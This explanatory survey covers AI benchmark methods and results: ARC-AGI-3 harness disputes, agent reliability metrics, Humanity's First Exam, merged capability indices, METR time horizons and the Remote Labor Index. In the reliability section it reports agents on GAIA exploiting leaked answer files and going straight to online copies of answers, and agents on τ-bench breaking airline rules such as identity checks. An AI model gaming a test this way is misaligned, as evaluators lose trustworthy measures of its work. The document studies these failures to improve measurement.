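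The provider adapter uses two features of the company's programming interface, or API. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read. "Compaction" condenses the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it moves.

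| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning greatly improves Astra's score on the standard harness but barely changes it with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. This suggests that Astra mainly needed to remember what it had already found out, and that extra reasoning on the standard harness partly made up for what it had forgotten. The adapter runs were also cheaper because Astra took fewer actions, which required fewer model calls.

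### The case for each harness

In the summer, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the company's view that a setup that discards a model's reasoning and early observations understates what customers would get from it. The article also describes a narrower complaint about fairness, that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of API without features that Anthropic's API already offered. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3%.

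OpenAI compared this figure with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores were for different sets of games. According to Noqta, a technology website, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, where it had scored 13.3% without the two settings. The official scores of 30.2% and 7.8% are for the harder semi-private games. The settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but the result did not show that Sol was better than Opus 5.

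ARC Prize wanted one minimal setup for every company, so that differences in scores would reflect differences between models. It also worried that a harness could contain human intelligence. A person who understands a type of game can write a strategy into the harness, and the score then partly measures that person's work. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system would not need such help, since its human testers received none.

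Chollet proposed banning any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. Developers could still use general-purpose API settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies with different settings would be harder to compare, but found this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

Chollet's rule is sensible. The people at the test centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so letting a model do the same makes the comparison with humans fairer. TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit for the 99.9%. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

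The standard harness remains useful for comparing companies' models. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on it, and that difference would be hard to interpret if each company had chosen its own settings. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and says that they are evidence on different questions. Comparing one kind with the other is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison, on the standard harness, was 62.7% with 7.8%.

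Scores from other companies' harnesses call for more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company's agent software raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 99.95%. Outside developers normally have access to only the 25 public games, and ARC Prize does not verify the scores they report. Such a result may well show that better memory helps Opus 5 as much as it helps Astra, but it is weaker evidence than a score on private games.

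### New games of a familiar kind

A model that has never seen any of the private games can still have trained on thousands of similar ones. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5, unlike its earlier models, after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, with rewards for exploring and discovering rules, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

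Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides indirect evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test cannot identify what Anthropic trained the model on. ARC Prize attributes the high ARC-AGI-3 score to better reasoning. It saw Opus 5 translate games into algebra and write its own equations for reflections, which it had not seen a model do before.

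Both explanations could be true, since practice at exploring strange games might well teach a model to reason about them better. But they have different implications for other kinds of games. Nobody has published a comparable test of Witness on GPT-6.2 Astra alongside its ARC-AGI-3 result, so it is still unclear whether one or both explain the strongest scores.

The foundation's annual contest shows that a system built for one test can score highly on it. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs without an internet connection. A year earlier, the best entry in a small preview contest scored 12.58%. Tufa Labs' score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard harness, although the two systems were tested on different private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built for the prize,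 so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that a system can do anything else. The evidence for Astra's breadth comes mainly from its other work, such as mathematics and programming.

### What near-perfect play supports

GPT-6 Astra finished all 55 semi-private games. If those games were a random sample of what ARC Prize's designers could produce, we could be 95% confident that Astra would finish at least about 95% of all such games. None of the champion matches could support an estimate of the success rate across a range of games. Astra's scores were also consistent, ranging from 96.7% to 99.9% across five settings of reasoning effort.

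ARC Prize found that Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* puts the average reduction at 51.7%. Astra often turned a game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of play. These results show that a language model can learn an unfamiliar game without instructions, which one could still doubt in March.

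Measured in money, the 99.9% run was less efficient than the testers. It cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers between $115 and $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or roughly $20 per game. The foundation's paper lists time and computing among the resources an intelligent system should save, but its score counts only actions. The price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, so the cost gap may not last.

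The class of games is narrow. A game changes only when the player acts, so thinking slowly carries no penalty. The board is a small grid of exact colours, and the player chooses from a few actions that always work as intended. No game takes a person more than about 20 minutes or requires a conversation with someone else. A driver or a nurse has none of these advantages, and a robot has to cope with blurred images, slipping fingers and objects that it cannot put back by pressing an undo key.

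In the RoboColosseum trials that autumn, GPT-6 Astra failed at the great majority of its robot tasks. Those tasks were also new to it, and most were much easier for people to understand than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

Astra's improvement at new games also did not come with an equal improvement at other on-screen tasks. On the standard harness, it scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet TNW reports that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many kinds of test, and that Astra did worse than Sol on some tasks, including banking support and reasoning about long documents.

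TNW reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize did not agree, saying it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was still lacking. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, did praise the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* as a step change in learning to solve new environments. According to ASCII, the foundation described ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

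This is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns one family of skills. The foundation had always expected to replace the test once models caught up. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

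## Repeated runs and changed conditions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a game it has never seen. An airline's customer service model, by contrast, gets mostly similar requests and has to handle them correctly every time, however customers word them.

τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service test that introduced pass^k (the probability that all k attempts succeed), brought this concern into the testing of AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools. The agent chats with a simulated customer, consults a database and takes actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking.

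In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating a task tests only part of an agent's reliability. They studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring requirements. A system should behave the same way each time (consistency), keep working when conditions change (robustness), recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do little damage when it fails (safety). The researchers turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

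| Dimension | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in every run | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | 1 − average difference between two runs' mixes of actions |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that differ between two runs |
| Consistency | Same cost and time | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean |
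| Robustness | Tool faults, altered formats, new wording (three measures) | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
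| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, on tasks with a violation |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that did something catastrophic once in a hundred tasks could still have a good average.

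### Fifteen models, five runs each

The study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest models are from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The study left out the remaining 24 because other researchers had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answers in the answer key.

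Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because small rounding differences depend on how busy the company's servers are. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and with renamed or reformatted data.

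The researchers also had to stop the agents from finding the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the results, describes three leaks in the GAIA setup. One file contained the correct answer, a file path revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to an online copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time would seem both accurate and dependable, so repeated runs alone would not have exposed the problem.

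### Steady failure counts as consistent

The outcome score, (2p − 1)², is based on the variance of the run results, p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when half of the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.36, while one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five.

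It is reasonable to give steady failure full marks for consistency. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of refund, the airline can find this out and send those requests to a person. An agent that approves the refund in three of five identical cases is harder to manage and gives customers with the same claim different answers.

An agent's outcome consistency score means little without its accuracy. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.85 scored by the most accurate agent, which completes 80%. The lowest score is 0.55, for an agent that completes about half of its tasks.

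The formula also makes one of the study's more surprising findings harder to interpret, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but a small model also gets a consistency score of 1 for every task that it always fails. A larger model that solves such a task in two of five runs scores only 0.04 for it, despite being more capable.

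Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but it would average 0.20 because some sets of five runs are lopsided by chance.

The researchers' first preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the preprint, reports a range of 30% to 75% based on that formula. Those scores aren't comparable with the tracker's current ones, but they still show the share of tasks on which all five of an agent's runs had the same outcome.

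The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run, such as searching or editing a file, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes it hard for a business to budget for them.

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

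### Broken tools and reworded requests

An agent's robustness score on Princeton's tracker is its accuracy under a changed condition divided by its original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 68% gives a score of 0.85. When tools timed out or returned errors, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95. Most also coped well with altered data formats, such as a date written as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15".

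Only two of the 15 scored at least 0.95 when the researchers reworded the instructions, and the lowest score was 0.76. This is surprising, because a failed database query would seem likely to cause more trouble than a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The older model GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may partly explain the result, since any paraphrase that lost a detail would lower the agent's score.

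Sensitivity to wording is an old problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a 2024 test in which each question came in 27 wordings and people rated how hard the questions were. According to Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Reliability*, a copy of that project's code page, the problem persisted in models released after the experiments, including OpenAI's o1. The newest models in the Princeton study did modestly better than earlier ones. The losses are now usually too small to make a capable agent look incapable, but a success rate measured with one wording may still be several points too high or too low for real customers.

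### Knowing when it will fail

An unreliable agent is much easier to use if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was that it had succeeded.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Suppose a company automatically blocks changes to its software when an agent is at least 85% sure that they contain a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the company will block many harmless changes.

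An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

The Brier score takes both into account. The agent that always reports 70% scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), or 0.79. A second agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

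Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54 for discrimination. A user who checked only its least confident answers would find few more mistakes than by checking the same number at random.

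Mistakes in a benchmark can distort these results. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct will look overconfident, and predictability scores did improve when Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that bad answer keys can also hide failures. Developers can easily blame a model's last few wrong answers on the questions if a benchmark is known to contain errors. Vendrow and colleagues therefore cleaned up 15 benchmarks, including six in mathematics ranging from single-step sums to high-school problems. They then looked for the hardest one on which a model got everything right.

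### Fewer broken rules

For the safety measures, a language model checked the records of the τ-bench conversations for broken rules. The agents had to verify customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, skipping the identity check is a violation even if the caller is the real customer, because the next caller might be an impostor.

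Recent models broke far fewer rules. On the tracker, compliance ranges from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Serious violations were rare, although the language model acting as judge could have made mistakes.

### Sixteen answers to an easy question

Google DeepMind has applied repeated runs to questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that involve skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following instructions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

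The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

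The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each could solve every family at least once. But on average they passed only 86% of the families under the stricter rule. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Astra's score fell from 98% to 92%, but it would have fallen much further if its mistakes had been spread evenly. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, so if each answer had independently had that chance of being right, it would have passed only 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. Its mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in a small number of families, equivalent to about ten of the 136, while it answered most of the others correctly every time. This unreliability is fairly manageable if users can find out which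 questions cause the mistakes.

Many of those questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Visual errors are common partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but a question with an image also produced at least about twice as many errors as one without. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong facts.

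Some visual failures recur in every run. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, eight models each attempted 2,876 items three times, and all eight failed 461 of the items (16%) every time. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Under the (2p − 1)² formula, a model that failed an item in all three runs would get a perfect consistency score for it.

### Questions that some model had already failed

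Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that models get wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how reliably the best models answer easy questions in general. They began with social-media posts of elementary mistakes by leading models. Like showcase demonstrations, these posts are selected, but for the most absurd failures people can find. From these and other examples, Kelly and colleagues listed basic skills and wrote new questions for each.

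The test includes a question only if at least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be simple and familiar, and a failure had to seem shocking in such a capable model. If only one easy question in 20 met these conditions, a model that failed 8% of the question families in the test might fail well under 1% of easy questions overall.

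The filter would also have let in some questions that models rarely get wrong. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts. If every attempt has a 99% chance of success, the chance of at least one mistake is still 18%, and one mistake is enough for the question to qualify. Models would usually do better on such a question the next time, even if they had not improved.

The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one, so the questions may include more of the weaknesses that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to share. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's first place.

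The test shows, as it was designed to, that a model can do very well on a single try at a set of questions and noticeably worse when it has to be right every time. The selection matters less for this result. The test is also better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because Kelly and colleagues counted successes as well as failures. They keep 432 of the questions private so developers can't train models on them. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) also announced a public competition in which people submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If later versions of the test use these questions, low scores on them will partly reflect the search for questions that models fail.

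### If accuracy gets high enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with the same accuracy can differ in other ways. Two agents on their tracker each complete about 50% of their tasks, but one scores 0.67 for outcome consistency and the other 0.55. All these measures could become unnecessary as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks.

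The critic is partly right, because outcome consistency does rise with accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time. Raising the success rate p on a task from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the consistency score from 0.36 to 0.64. The measure therefore adds less information as p approaches 1. Discrimination need not rise with accuracy, since an agent can become more accurate without getting better at recognising its remaining mistakes.

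A success rate of 90% may be enough if a person reviews the agent's work. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, Rabanser and colleagues think reliability will stop being a separate issue only when accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99.9% and about once every ten days at 99.999%.

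Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide this difference, and that ordinary testing takes a great many runs to measure such rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.999% of the time, evaluators would need to see about 300,000 successes in a row.

Reliability could also improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. When they published their preprint, Rabanser and colleagues calculated that agents would reach a perfect reliability score within three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They concede that they can't be sure yet, and two years of data can't settle the question.

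The models in the Princeton study are already several releases old. The final version added GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, and again accuracy rose clearly while reliability rose much less. It did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Humanity's First Exam includes both, but it tests single answers without tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. The Princeton results are therefore good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weak evidence about how reliable the best agents are now.

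### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that knows several ways to do a job may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or give less weight to measures that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible, but it means the overall score can't rank agents for every use.

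The objection applies mainly to the measures of how an agent works. Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeds. A writing assistant could produce a different story every time and still score 1, as long as every story was good enough.

### People make mistakes too

People also make mistakes on easy questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions in Humanity's First Exam, while the best models scored 96% to 98%. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly, so the selection favoured the humans. An average of 90.8% implies that more than a third of the questions had one wrong answer among the four raters.

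A fair comparison with the models' 86% would require people to answer each question 16 times too. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would get all 16 right 21% of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because people's mistakes, like Astra's, may be concentrated on a few questions. It could also be lower if people get bored.

Earlier research also suggests that a perfect score is the wrong standard for people. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) reports that a significant portion of human participants had trouble with mathematical word problems and fell for some trick questions, often giving the same wrong answers as the models. In a study described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), 28 people graded computing assignments with a shared marking guide. They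 hardly agreed with one another and were inconsistent even when regrading their own work. Grading calls for much more judgement than counting mugs, though, so this is weak evidence of how often people would fail the Google test.

These results undermine the idea that a machine must be perfect before anyone can rely on it. But human and machine errors still differ in how easily an employer can guard against them. Employers have a good idea of which mistakes people tend to make and can arrange checks for them, which is harder to do for a system that proves theorems but miscounts mugs. Humanity's First Exam can't establish how common such surprising errors are, because every question had to be one on which a failure would look absurd.

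## Broad test batteries and tests of paid work

Humanity's Last Exam consists of short questions, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games. A claim about an AI system's general capability needs evidence from many more kinds of task, and a rule for combining the results. Some researchers combine all the results into one number, while others report a separate score for each ability. Another approach is to measure how long a task an AI system can complete, or how much paid work it can do to a professional standard.

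### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a merged score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predict the model's score on the benchmark as

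score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the paper's units, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 12% and GPT-5 would score 90%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of zero, both would score above 99%, so their scores would be too close to distinguish the two models.

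Ho and colleagues chose the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the method depends on different models having been tested on some of the same benchmarks. Suppose GPT-4 was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and GPT-5 on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark indicate how far apart the models are, and therefore how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one, even though neither model was tested on both.

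For convenience, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scores 150. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and then found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-5 by 24 points, more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

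An index value means little without a translation into results on particular tasks. Epoch AI provides one with curves that give the expected score on each benchmark for any value of the index. These curves indicate what range of tasks a system can do and how often it is expected to succeed, but only for the kinds of task in the benchmarks.

### What a single number hides

The index works only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that 15 benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But a benchmark run on models released years apart will correlate with almost any other, since the newer models are better at nearly everything. The correlations are therefore good evidence of broad progress over time,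 but weaker evidence that the leading models of a given month are equally good at everything.

Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of much the same data in which a second number, nicknamed "Claudiness", captured a combination of strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

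People fit the single scale even less well. Most people solve nearly all simple visual puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the reverse. A single score therefore can't rank people and models correctly on both.

A merged score also depends on which tests go into it. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 on another merged score, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added some tests and dropped one that had become too easy, and the lead shrank to 57–55. Three days after that, it added two more tests and the models tied at 53, although neither model had changed since the first scores.

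The Epoch index has the same weakness. Its list of benchmarks grows, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions.

### Profiles of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a profile, which reports several abilities separately. The profile is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on human mental tests. The paper defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides these abilities into ten areas worth 10% each. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%.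 GPT-5 scored 0% for storing new long-term memories because it could not keep what it learned in one conversation for the next.

The zero for long-term memory is more useful to a prospective user than the 57% total. A system with full marks in the other nine areas would score 90%, but would have to relearn an office's procedures every day. The choice of areas is also open to question, since the theory describes how abilities group in people, and they may group differently in machines.

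*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model rates each question on every scale, from zero for no demand to five or more for a very high one. The researchers then plot how often an AI succeeds at each level of a scale and define its ability on that scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

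This makes it possible to predict success on an untested task by rating its demands and comparing them with the AI's abilities. The researchers trained a program to do this for 15 language models. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked from the questions' wording, especially on benchmarks it had not seen. This comes close to giving someone who has watched a demonstration a way to judge which other tasks the system can do. However, the evidence covers text questions and models that are now old, and the predictions can only be as good as the language model's ratings of task demands.

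### Task length as a measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures capability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has the agent attempt the task, and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The usual form of the curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, can be written as

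P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the agent's "time horizon" and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

A 50% success rate is too low for most uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 1.4. If the curve held at the extremes, the model would succeed on about 5% of tasks that take a person eight hours, and would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less.

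The horizon is measured in human working time, which is also easy to mistake for the time an agent can work unattended, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. An agent might take ten minutes or two days to finish a task that takes a human eight hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

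The interval is so wide because the test contains too few tasks that a strong model fails. To locate the point where success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the latest models. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the trend. Opus 4.6 was close to that limit, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since, so measuring the horizons of today's best models precisely would require longer tasks. Epoch AI and METR have built one such test, MirrorCode, in which an AI can spend weeks rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The best score as of July was 56%.

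*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data on 228 software tasks. It finds that how long a task takes people is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. It also recommends reporting the whole curve of success against task length as a fuller summary than the 50% point. This seems right, because two agents with the same 50% point can differ greatly on short tasks.

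All of METR's original tasks involve software or research. When METR applied the method to other fields in 2025, using less reliable data, horizons differed between fields by more than a factor of 100. A 14-hour horizon on a kind of programming work is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could complete 14 hours of bookkeeping or interior design.

### Freelance projects with a human judge

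The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have already paid for. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, and the company Scale AI collected them from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with what the paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if its work is at least as good.

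United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives the first results, from October 2025. The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. Later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in the summer of 2026, and from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Share of projects passed | Projects out of 240 |
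|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The record rose from six projects to 99 in 13 months. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 would run from about 35% to 48%, above every earlier model's score. Success across so many professions is much better evidence of breadth than a few impressive designs on a company's website.

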